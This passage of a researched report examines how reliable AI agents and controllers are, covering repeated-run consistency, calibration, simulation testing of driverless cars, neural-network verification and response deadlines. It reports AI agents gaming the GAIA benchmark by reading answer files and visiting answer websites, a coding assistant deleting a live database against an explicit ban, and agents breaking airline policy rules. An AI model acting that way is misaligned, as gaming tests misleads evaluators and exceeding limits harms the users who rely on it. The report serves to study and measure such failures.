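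The paper describes five runs per task, but the tracker's scores for the 26 airline tasks fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, and no number of successes in 130 attempts rounds to it. The other models' scores also fit three runs. With three runs, every task with mixed results scores exactly one ninth for consistency, so the number of such tasks can be calculated.

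The table below does this for six models. The data come from Princeton's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and, for Google's models, from its *Provider* page. Some counts are ranges because the scores do not show whether a mixed task succeeded once or twice.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks solved every time | Mixed results | Tasks never solved |
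|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 18–19 | 6 | 1–2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 12–15 | 10 | 1–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |

GPT-5.5 solved 23 or 24 of the 26 tasks at least once but only 18 or 19 every time, so on about a fifth of the tasks a single run would have been a misleading guide to the next. The gaps between models are small in absolute terms. GPT-5.5 scores higher on consistency than GPT-5.2 because of a single task.

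Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, gets a higher consistency score than Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because it fails many of the same tasks in every run. The effect is even clearer on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, where Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both score 0.84 for outcome consistency, but Haiku answers 12.9% of the questions correctly and Flash 79.2%.

Surprisingly, smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Smaller models could also appear more consistent by consistently failing. Gemini 2.5 Flash is more consistent than the larger 2.5 Pro on the airline tasks, with 8 mixed results against 10, but it is also less accurate, and the two score the same on GAIA. All-of-k success avoids this ambiguity because consistent failure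 does not raise the score.

The agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in its choice of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order. The order often doesn't matter when a research assistant reads two documents, but a plant operator who opens a drain before closing the inlet may cause a spill.

Their use of time and computing power also varied, especially on GAIA. Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions on hard questions than on easy ones. A controller that behaved this way would be slowest in the hardest situations, when it might have the least time.

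### Corrections to the scores

An earlier version of the study used a faulty consistency formula. It divided the variance of a task's results by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. The variance estimate included a standard correction for small samples, so any task with mixed results over five runs had a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25, which the software raised to zero. An agent that succeeded four times in five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded three times in five.

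The Princeton researchers blame the small-sample correction, but removing only that would have left the ratio at exactly 1 and the score still at zero. The new formula works because it also divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible for a pass-or-fail task.

The team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers. Each question's folder also contained the correct answer, and some file paths included the benchmark's name, a clue that the agent was taking a known test. In many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team removed the answers and the benchmark's name and blocked the common websites. Engineers who test a controller in a simulator face a similar risk if the controller can read simulation values that no real sensor would supply.

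The earlier version covered 14 models and 18 months of releases, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*. The main conclusion, that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, did not change after the corrections and the addition of newer models.

Mistakes in the answer key can also distort the results, because an agent that is sure of a correct solution looks overconfident if that solution is wrongly marked as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.56 for calibration on all 50 airline tasks but 0.77 on the 26 verified tasks.

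### Whether an agent knows when it has failed

When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Calibration is useful for planning but may not help with any particular decision. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue to which answers are wrong. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

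Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has improved less evenly. On the airline tasks, calibration rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, and discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79 between versions 2.5 and 3.5 of Google's Flash models, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57.

Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average accuracy on the tracker, 80%, but its discrimination on the airline tasks is only 0.52. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 15 failures in 78 attempts, but it gives little support for letting the model decide when to hand over control. A fallback controller that took over whenever such a model reported low confidence would step in almost at random. Because the model usually succeeds, about four in five takeovers would interrupt a run it would have got right.

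The agents also rated their confidence after they had already changed the bookings, whereas a controller would need the rating before it acted. Rabanser and colleagues relied on the agents' own ratings because the companies that sell access to these models do not reveal the models' internal calculations. A plant owner that runs its own model could use those calculations to look for other signs of doubt.

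### Reworded tasks and failing tools

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. Many of the same agents did worse when the task was merely reworded, which Rabanser and colleagues found counterintuitive. Rewording cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GAIA by almost a third. Newer models generally did better, and GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on the reworded airline tasks.

The contrast may be partly due to how mild the faults were. Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, usually a timeout or a server error. But in the paper's pseudocode, the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten would persist after all three retries, so roughly 2% of calls would fail. An agent that made ten calls would have about a 19% chance of at least one failure. High scores on such a test do not show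 that an agent could cope with a sensor that stays broken.

An agent that performs poorly can also get a high robustness score, because the score compares each agent only with itself. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.98 for robustness on the airline tasks, but it solves so few of them that its accuracy cannot fall much.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that such tests could have given warning of the Replit incident, in which a coding assistant deleted a live database. Testers could have reworded the instructions and checked whether the assistant still followed the ban on deleting the database. This test is sensible, but Rabanser and colleagues matched their metrics to the incident after it happened, so they haven't proven that the test would have caught this failure.

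### Broken rules

An agent can complete a task and still break a rule while doing it. For example, it might correctly change a passenger's flight without first checking the caller's identity. This does no harm if the caller is the passenger, but an impostor could use the missing check to change someone else's flight. Similarly, a plant controller might reach the right temperature by briefly exceeding a pressure limit.

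Newer models break rules far less often. The published compliance scores imply that Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of its 78 airline attempts, compared with four attempts for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity. However, GPT-5.5's five violations averaged 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high, so GPT-4o, which rated them, must have rated at least one as high. These ratings are uncertain because a language model made them, and the team wants to check such judgements against human ones in future work.

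### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

Accuracy rises from 17% to 75% between the lowest and highest overall reliability scores on the tracker, 0.69 and 0.87. The difference in reliability looks small partly because even weak agents score above 0.8 for robustness, which leaves little room to improve. The two increases are closer as shares of the gap between the lower figure and a perfect score, at 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability.

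The overall score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it would appear more reliable if it solved more tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes close to this on the airline tasks, with an accuracy of 59% and a Brier score of 0.60.

Recent progress looks better when measured by all-of-k success. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the number of airline tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19, a gain at least as large as the one in average accuracy. The number with mixed results fell only from six to five. The newer model can therefore be trusted with more of these tasks, but it is nearly as likely as its predecessor to give different results when a task is repeated. On GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

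### Whether enough capability would settle the matter

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, so raising accuracy may not be enough to make a model consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that never makes a mistake is also perfectly consistent, but they regard current models as far from perfect accuracy.

The accuracy a system needs depends on how many times it has to succeed. If its average accuracy is a, its chance of succeeding in all k attempts is at least 1 − k(1 − a), however the failures are spread. At 99.9% accuracy, a system would succeed in all of eight attempts at least 99.2% of the time, so a separate measure of consistency would add little. But for a controller that makes 36,000 decisions an hour, even 99.99% accuracy guarantees no minimum chance of an hour without an error. Average accuracy may therefore be enough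 to judge an assistant that does a few tasks a day, but not a real-time controller.

### From office tasks to control

Booking flights and answering questions are also very different from running a plant. The agents had up to five minutes for an airline task and could retry a failed call, while a vehicle may have only a fraction of a second to respond. The scores therefore do not predict how well the same models would control machinery.

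The method carries over better, but for many controllers that use a trained network, engineers would need to repeat each situation with small, realistic changes, much as the Princeton team reworded its tasks. These controllers always compute the same output from the same input, so repeating a run with identical input reveals nothing new. In operation, their inputs vary through sensor noise, wear and changing loads. A language-model agent needs tests with both identical and changed inputs because its output can vary even when the input stays the same.

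Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate reliability in the classical sense, because open-ended agents lack a clear definition of failure, a known range of demands and fixed operating conditions. Plants have an advantage because their engineers can usually specify all three. For instance, they know the pressure limit and the range of materials and flow rates they designed the plant for.

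They also have reason to set a higher standard. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to normal use.

### What a few successful runs prove

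Five successes in five runs earn a perfect consistency score, but they are weak evidence about the next run. After n successes and no failures, the highest failure probability that remains plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), assuming that the runs are independent:

| Successful runs without a failure | Failure probability still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
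| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Combining the tasks gives a tighter limit, but only on the average failure probability. If an agent had succeeded in all 78 airline attempts, that average would be at most 3.8%. The agent could still fail one of the 26 tasks more than half the time, because it would have attempted each task only three times.

A small sample can therefore show that an agent is unreliable much more easily than it can show that the agent is reliable. One failure after two successes shows that an agent does not always succeed. A laboratory may be able to complete the 3,000 or so clean runs in the last row of the table, especially in simulation, but they would all cover a single situation unless the testers varied the conditions.

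## Simulation, stress tests and mathematical proof

Dangerous failures are too rare in ordinary operation for engineers to count them before a system goes into service. Engineers can find failures sooner by running the system under harder conditions than normal or by simulating dangerous situations on a computer. For some neural networks, they can also prove mathematically that a particular wrong output will never occur.

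### Accelerated testing

Manufacturers have long tested durable products by making conditions worse than normal. An electronic part that should last 20 years may fail within weeks in a hot oven, and engineers use the known effect of heat on wear to estimate its life at room temperature. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, adapted this idea to AI. Software doesn't usually age, so heating it or storing it for longer is no use, but testers can speed up its failures in other ways:

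- More cycles: testers run the system more often than its users would. A car that drives 200 miles a day should reveal its failures about ten times sooner than one that drives 20.
- Harder inputs: testers choose inputs that the system is likely to get wrong, such as photographs of identical twins for face recognition, or add noise to ordinary inputs.
- Harsher environments: testers run the system in conditions that its training data did not cover, such as unusual weather.

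Running more test cycles leaves the failure rate per mile unchanged, so the results need no conversion. Harder inputs and harsher environments raise the failure rate, so testers need to know by how much. Hong and colleagues call this the acceleration factor and regard modelling it as the key step. For a part tested in an oven, testers can calculate the factor from physical laws. No comparable law predicts how many more mistakes a neural network will make as its camera images get noisier.

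Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers attacked an image classifier with small image changes calculated to mislead it, while retraining it to resist them. Its accuracy could fall under attack and then recover with training. The experiment shows how the classifier performs under those attacks at those strengths, but it gives no failure rate for normal use, because nobody knows how often a camera would record such images.

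If testers know how common hard conditions are, they can use the failure rate in those conditions to work out how much they add to the overall failure rate. For example, if a network misreads 2% of road signs in thick fog, and 0.5% of signs appear in thick fog, fog causes it to misread one sign in 10,000 overall.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then weight each result to correct for this.

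Suppose that on one trip in 10,000, another car swerves into the lane just ahead of a driverless car, a manoeuvre known as a cut-in. If the driverless car crashes in 1% of cut-ins and never otherwise, its true crash rate is one per million trips. A simulator that copied ordinary traffic would need to run about ten million trips to produce ten crashes.

If the testers instead program a cut-in on half of all trips, the car will meet about 1,000 cut-ins in 2,000 trips and crash ten times. The raw crash rate, one in 200, is far too high because cut-ins are 5,000 times more common in the test than on the road. Each crash therefore gets a weight equal to the probability of its situation in ordinary traffic divided by the probability in the test:

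(1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 0.0002.

The ten crashes have a total weight of 0.002. Dividing by 2,000 trips gives the correct rate of one crash per million trips, using a small fraction of the trips otherwise needed. In a full traffic simulation, other cars choose a manoeuvre several times a second, so the weight for a trip is the product of the ratios for all those choices.

The method is unbiased (right on average) only if the test can produce every situation in which the car might crash. Even then, a single test can mislead. Suppose the car also has an unknown fault that causes one crash per million trips without a cut-in, which doubles its true crash rate. The test includes only 1,000 such trips, so it has a 99.9% chance of missing the fault and reporting about half the true rate. If the fault does cause a crash during the test, the crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to one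 crash per 1,000 trips, which is 500 times too high. Importance sampling is therefore much better at measuring dangers that testers anticipated than unexpected ones.

### Faster tests of driverless cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose when a simulated car should make a dangerous manoeuvre. The rest of the time, the surrounding cars drove as people do in recorded traffic. Most moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash and are no use for training, so the researchers trained the network only on the critical ones, discarding 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

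The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The driverless car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and about once in 310 in the more dangerous traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 drives in the dangerous traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic, so the method was about 2,100 times faster. For 25-kilometre trips, it was about 940 times faster.

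The agreement is good evidence for the method because Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million ordinary drives, enough to check the result directly. The check was necessary because, when they trained the network differently, the surrounding cars caused more crashes but the weighted result underestimated the true rate.

They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on test tracks. At Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, they needed 117 tests, about 180,000 times fewer than the estimated 21 million needed in ordinary traffic. However, nobody could run 21 million tests to confirm that the 117 gave the right crash rate.

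Members of the same group have since tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving program that many researchers use. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, which has traffic lights, roundabouts and a busy main road. The researchers estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They note that the program may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result can't be used to judge those systems.

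An earlier study of the same software, *TeraSim* (2025), put its crash rate at about 2,000 times the human one. The later ratio is about half that, more because the human rate used for comparison rose than because the software's estimated crash rate fell. The human rate rose from 1.86 to 3.00 per million miles, while the software's fell by only 28%, from 4.16 to 3.01 per thousand miles.

The laps also exposed specific faults. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because it ignored traffic lights when predicting other cars' movements.

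Other researchers look for such faults without estimating a crash rate. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes methods that adjust the movements of surrounding vehicles until a collision occurs, and others that use language models to generate collision paths. These methods can give developers a list of faults to fix, but the number of crashes they produce does not measure safety unless each situation is weighted by how often it arises.

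### Whether the simulator matches reality

Weighting gives a crash rate for the simulator's version of ordinary traffic. Before applying that rate to real roads, engineers have to show that situations arise about as often in the simulator as they do in real traffic, and that simulated drivers respond to them realistically. If the test includes the whole car, the simulated sensor images and the car's response to the brakes and steering must be realistic too.

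Liu and colleagues checked their simulated human drivers against police records from Michigan. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles and the real ones 3.00. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains that each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the chances of such errors until the simulated crashes resembled the real ones. The match therefore shows mainly that the adjustment worked. Predicting crashes in a city whose records were not used in the adjustment would be a stronger test.

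Good overall agreement can also hide errors in the rarest events. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) warns that a crash model may do well on combined figures or substitutes for crashes, yet miss the extreme cases. Those cases matter most here, and there are few real examples to check the model against.

Another weakness is how the simulator selects dangerous moments. The testers treat the driverless software as a closed box, so the simulator uses a model of human driving to estimate whether a manoeuvre could cause a crash. If the software makes a mistake that no person would make, it may do so at a moment the model rates as harmless. The simulator will not make such moments more common, so testers may miss the mistake, as with the unknown fault in the cut-in example.

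The Autoware tests also left out perception, the part of the software that recognises objects in sensor data. Liu and colleagues instead gave the program the exact positions of surrounding vehicles, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by the car failing to detect something. They acknowledge this gap and suggest adding simulated sensor data in future.

Engineers can measure the gap by repeating simulated tests with a real car. Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Fremont and colleagues did this on a test track. They found that 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

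A simulated failure that does not recur wastes some of the developers' time. The 6.7% of apparently safe tests that turned out to be unsafe are more worrying, because engineers would normally have no reason to repeat them. The true share is uncertain, since the 93.3% figure could come from as few as 15 tests, 14 of them safe. It would also differ for another simulator or car, so each developer has to measure its own.

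Track tests with a complete car avoid many of these problems, but they are slow. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla with a dummy car and a dummy child mounted on low robotic platforms. The Tesla avoided both in all ten tests, but with so few tests, a failure probability of up to 26% per test remains plausible.

### From sample points to every input

In simulation, Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware something like a driving test, covering 14 skills such as turning left across traffic. Each skill had between 33 and 99 test cases of varying difficulty. They ran each case three times, and Autoware failed a skill if it collided in any run. It passed six skills. It collided in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

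Relying on a passed test means assuming that a car that copes with one situation will also cope with similar ones. But Autoware got stuck in the roundabout only when the other car was in a very specific position, which a set of sample cases could easily have missed. Testing more cases would shrink the gaps between tested situations but not eliminate them.

Formal verification closes those gaps for the network itself by proving that, for every input in a stated region, the output stays within a stated limit. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "provability" for the extent to which such guarantees are possible.

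### How a verifier works

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and passes on the result. A common type, the ReLU, passes on zero if the sum is negative.

A tiny controller might have two such units. Its input x is the difference between a tank's temperature and its target, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x). The output is their sum, which sets how far a valve moves. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

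The simplest method calculates the range of each unit separately. Both units produce values between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit, because it allows for both units reaching 1 at the same time, which is impossible. The verifier, the program that searches for the proof, therefore splits the input range in two. When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is always 0, so the output is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is always 0, so the output is again at most 1. The limit holds for every possible x.

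Splitting soon takes a lot of computation, because each unit that could be either zero or positive doubles the number of combinations. 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers use tighter ranges to rule out large groups of combinations at once and split only where necessary.

A constraint solver tackles the same problem by searching for an input that would break the limit. When some combination of zero and positive units leads to a contradiction, the solver records the reason and skips every other combination with the same flaw. If it eliminates all the combinations, the limit holds. If it finds an input that breaks the limit, engineers can use this counterexample to correct the network. If it runs out of time first, the result is inconclusive.

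### ACAS Xu and larger networks

The standard example of proving rules about neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 networks to replace a very large table of advice. Each network uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to select one of five options, from no turn to a strong turn left or right. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a constraint solver to check rules for these networks. One rule was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved some rules for every input in the specified ranges and found counterexamples to others. Each network had only 300 units between its inputs and outputs.

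Verifiers can now be run on much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven verifiers on 25 sets of problems. One set still used ACAS Xu, and another used VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters in its standard form, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

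The properties proved for large networks are usually narrower than those proved for small ones. For an image classifier, a typical problem is to prove that small changes to one particular photograph will not change the label, and the proof does not cover other photographs. The ACAS Xu proofs can cover a wide range of encounters partly because each network has only five inputs, whereas a colour image may have more than 100,000. Some verifiers can handle larger networks by giving up certainty. NNV, for example, includes a faster method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

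Verifiers can make mistakes. In the competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. When verifiers disagreed, the organisers required a working counterexample from any verifier that claimed a property was false. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other verifier found a counterexample. Rounding can cause errors, because a limit that holds in exact arithmetic may fail by a small margin on a real computer.

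For AI systems that change often, proofs have an advantage over test mileage because engineers can redo them faster. Retraining a network invalidates the old proof, but engineers can run the verifier again on the new version. The competition allowed at most six hours for a whole set of problems, whereas a fleet of cars may need years to rebuild its driving record.

### What a proof leaves uncovered

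The property that engineers prove may not be enough to ensure safety. A network proven never to advise a drone to fly straight at an approaching aircraft could still steer the drone into a second aircraft. Engineers have to write down every property that matters, which is much easier for a pressure limit than for good driving on a crowded street.

A proof also takes the inputs as given. If radar reports that an aircraft is five kilometres away when it is really one, the network may give the correct advice for five kilometres and the aircraft may still collide. Engineers can widen the region to allow for known measurement errors, but this does not help if the radar misses the aircraft. Protecting against such failures requires checks during operation or better sensors.

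Most competition problems concern a single output, but a controller's outputs affect its later inputs. CORA, another verifier in the contest, can also analyse a network together with equations for the machine it controls, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time. The proof depends on those equations. If they assume dry tyres, the proof does not apply on ice, so engineers again have to check a model against reality.

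A partial proof can still reduce the testing that a controller needs. Suppose a plant controller must have no more than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, and a proof rules out dangerous outputs in conditions that make up 99.9% of operating time. If the sensors and other equipment work correctly, the controller can have up to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour in the remaining conditions and still meet the limit. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 failure-free hours in those conditions, which the plant experiences for only about nine hours a year. Nearly all of the testing would have to be done in a simulator, under the conditions for which engineers have the least real data to validate the simulator.

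## Meeting the deadline, and what takes over when the AI fails

An AI's decision can cause an accident if it arrives late, even when engineers have proved the AI's outputs safe. Engineers therefore work out how much time the AI has for each decision and check that it stays within that limit. They also install simpler equipment to take over when the AI is late or wrong.

### The time budget

In a plant, the sensor, computer and valve must together respond within the process safety time. InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, first subtracts a delay for the tolerance of the trip setting, since a trip set at 50 bar might not act until 51. It then compares the remaining time with the response times engineers expect at the end of the equipment's service life. If a shut-off valve closes in 5 seconds when new and slows by 3% of that time each year, it takes 6.5 seconds after ten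 years, which leaves the AI 1.5 seconds less than it had in the acceptance tests.

Engineers differ on when the available response time starts. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, counts it from when the process reaches the trip point, which comes after the original fault. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says in its *Functional Safety Podcast* that usage has become so confused that the IEC 61511 committee is replacing "process safety time" with "maximum equipment response time". The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) notes that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins.

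The same arithmetic applies when the danger comes from outside the machine. Suppose a car is travelling at 64 km/h (17.9 metres a second) when its lidar, a laser scanner, first detects a stationary lorry 45 metres ahead. If full braking slows the car by 7 metres a second every second, it needs 22.8 metres to stop. That leaves 22.2 metres, or 1.24 seconds, before the brakes must be fully on. If a lidar scan takes 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, the software has 0.84 seconds.

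He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed the free driving program Autoware.Universe on a full-size vehicle. It took 0.52 seconds on average to get from sensor data to a decision, which fits the budget. But the 99th percentile was 1.04 seconds and the maximum was 1.42, both of which would be too late. With a delay of 1.42 seconds, the car would hit the lorry at 43 km/h.

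However, each of those totals is exactly the sum of the figures for the program's four stages. The slowest run took 1.42 seconds only if all four stages were at their slowest in that run. It was probably faster, and the published figures do not show whether any run took longer than 0.84 seconds.

Passing data between parts of the program, which involves no AI, took 0.37 of the 0.52 seconds. He and Shi estimate that their method of passing data would cut the average to 0.29 seconds, although they installed it in only one of the four stages. Robots also have delays outside the AI model. In measurements reported by *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), a robot's AI model took 62 milliseconds to choose its movements, and the camera and the robot's response to the command added another 66.

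### Worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time is the longest that a program can take on a given computer, for any input and starting condition that the design allows. The average execution time puts no useful limit on it. If 999 runs take 1 millisecond each and one takes 500, the average is about 1.5 milliseconds.

On a simple processor that runs one program, engineers can work out the longest the program could take by finding the longest path through the code and adding up the time for each instruction. An ordinary image-recognition network does the same multiplications for every image, but the time for each step depends on what else the computer is doing. The network's weights arrive almost at once if they are in the cache, a small, fast memory beside the processor, but if another program has just displaced them, the processor has to fetch them from main memory, which is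 slower. Most large networks also run on a graphics processor (GPU), and the main processor usually starts each run and collects the result while handling logs, files and other programs, so this other work can delay the result.

Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues measured this effect at NVIDIA, which makes GPUs, in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026). They ran a small image classifier 50,000 times while other programs read files and filled memory. The median run took 0.83 milliseconds, but the slowest took 98 milliseconds longer than the fastest, even though the launching program had a processor core to itself. In a controller that decides ten times a second, such a stall would use up almost all of the 100 milliseconds between decisions. If one run in 50,000 stalled this way, the controller would stall about every 83 minutes.

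The team then moved the whole loop onto the GPU, so that the main processor no longer started each run. Across five classifiers, the gap between the fastest and slowest runs fell below 0.1 milliseconds. NVIDIA was testing its own product, and the design does not control competition for the GPU's cache and memory.

High percentiles can also miss the slowest runs. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) reports that a classifier under light memory pressure averaged 1.47 milliseconds per run, with a 99th percentile of 1.61 milliseconds, but the slowest of 2,000 runs took 6.79 milliseconds.

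The slowest run in a test does not set an upper limit on how long a decision can take. By the same reasoning as for failure-free hours, 50,000 runs without a late answer show with 95% confidence only that at most about 6 in 100,000 runs are late. At ten decisions a second, that could still mean about two late decisions an hour.

Changing the order in which a processor runs its tasks can shorten the delays. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that this reduced the worst delay between the lidar and the collision detector by 63%, to under 25 milliseconds, in a simulated version of Autoware. But each such method improves only one layer of the system. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a survey of this work, finds no combination of these methods that yet guarantees the safety of a whole driving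 system.

### Answers of unpredictable length

Answer length is a further source of delay in language models, and steadier hardware cannot remove it. The models write an answer in small pieces called tokens and stop only when they generate an end marker, so nobody knows beforehand how long the answer will be. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports that lengths in real use are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long answers are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

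*Actions as Language* (2025) reports a median time of 6.1 seconds and a maximum of 48.8 seconds over 30 runs of a robot model that writes out its reasoning before each movement. In about a tenth of cases, the model produced a badly formatted answer and had to try again.

General-purpose models can be slower still. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four of them steered a real Toyota around cones in a car park. The median time between a model's last action and its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. With Astra, the car typically moved about four metres between taking a picture and receiving the command based on it. Each model had only one trial of up to three attempts, and the times include delays from the software and network connection around the model.

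Engineers can cap the length of an answer, but the cap may cut it off before the model gives a usable command. *TimelyLLM* (2024) describes splitting the output into segments of limited length and estimating the worst-case time from the number of tokens left and the model's recent writing speed. This estimate will be wrong if the computer slows down.

Another solution is to separate the command from the explanation. In *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a model for guiding drones takes 51 milliseconds to produce a one-token command and 150 to write a sentence about the scene. Only the command has to meet the deadline, and the model writes descriptions less often, in the background. *AutoMoT* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving and reports 37 milliseconds per decision, compared with up to 10.5 seconds for an earlier model. But it does not report how much the times vary between decisions, so the comparison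 does not show how often either model would be late.

### A deadline test on a real car

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a deadline could predict which driving models would work on a car at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They required a new plan within 1.2 seconds in at least 95% of cases. Of the six models they timed on the car, five met the deadline when only the model's computing time counted, but only three did when the whole process counted, from camera image to finished plan.

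The two models with the highest benchmark scores both failed. One of them, DriveVA, needed 1.03 seconds to compute a plan but typically took 1.50 seconds to deliver it, because the car also had to convert images and wait for the next frame. By the time the car was following a plan, the image used to make that plan was typically 2.26 seconds old.

Huang and colleagues then let five of the models drive a 143-metre route at up to 4 metres a second, with a safety driver ready to take over. The two that had failed the timing test completed none of their ten trips, while the three that had passed completed 14 of 15. But one of those two, ReCogDrive, had missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, which is too little to explain its five failures.

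To isolate the effect of delay, the team added it to the plans of LTF, a faster model. LTF still completed all its trips with one extra second of delay but failed both trips with two. The 1.2-second limit was therefore stricter than necessary on this slow route. It would be much too loose in the example of the stationary lorry, where the software had 0.84 seconds.

The measurements so far compare as follows:

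| System | Typical time | Slow cases | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, light memory pressure (*Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*) | 1.47 ms (mean) | 6.79 ms (slowest) | 2,000 runs |
| Image classifier, other programs running (Sinha and colleagues) | 0.83 ms (median) | 98 ms between fastest and slowest | 50,000 runs |
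| Autoware on a vehicle (He and Shi) | 522 ms (mean) | At most 1,418 ms | Five 10-minute runs |
| DriveVA on a car (Huang and colleagues) | 1.50 s (median) | 1.55–1.59 s (95th percentile) | Four drives |
| Robot model that writes out its reasoning (*Actions as Language*) | 6.1 s (median) | 48.8 s (slowest) | 30 runs |

### The Simplex architecture

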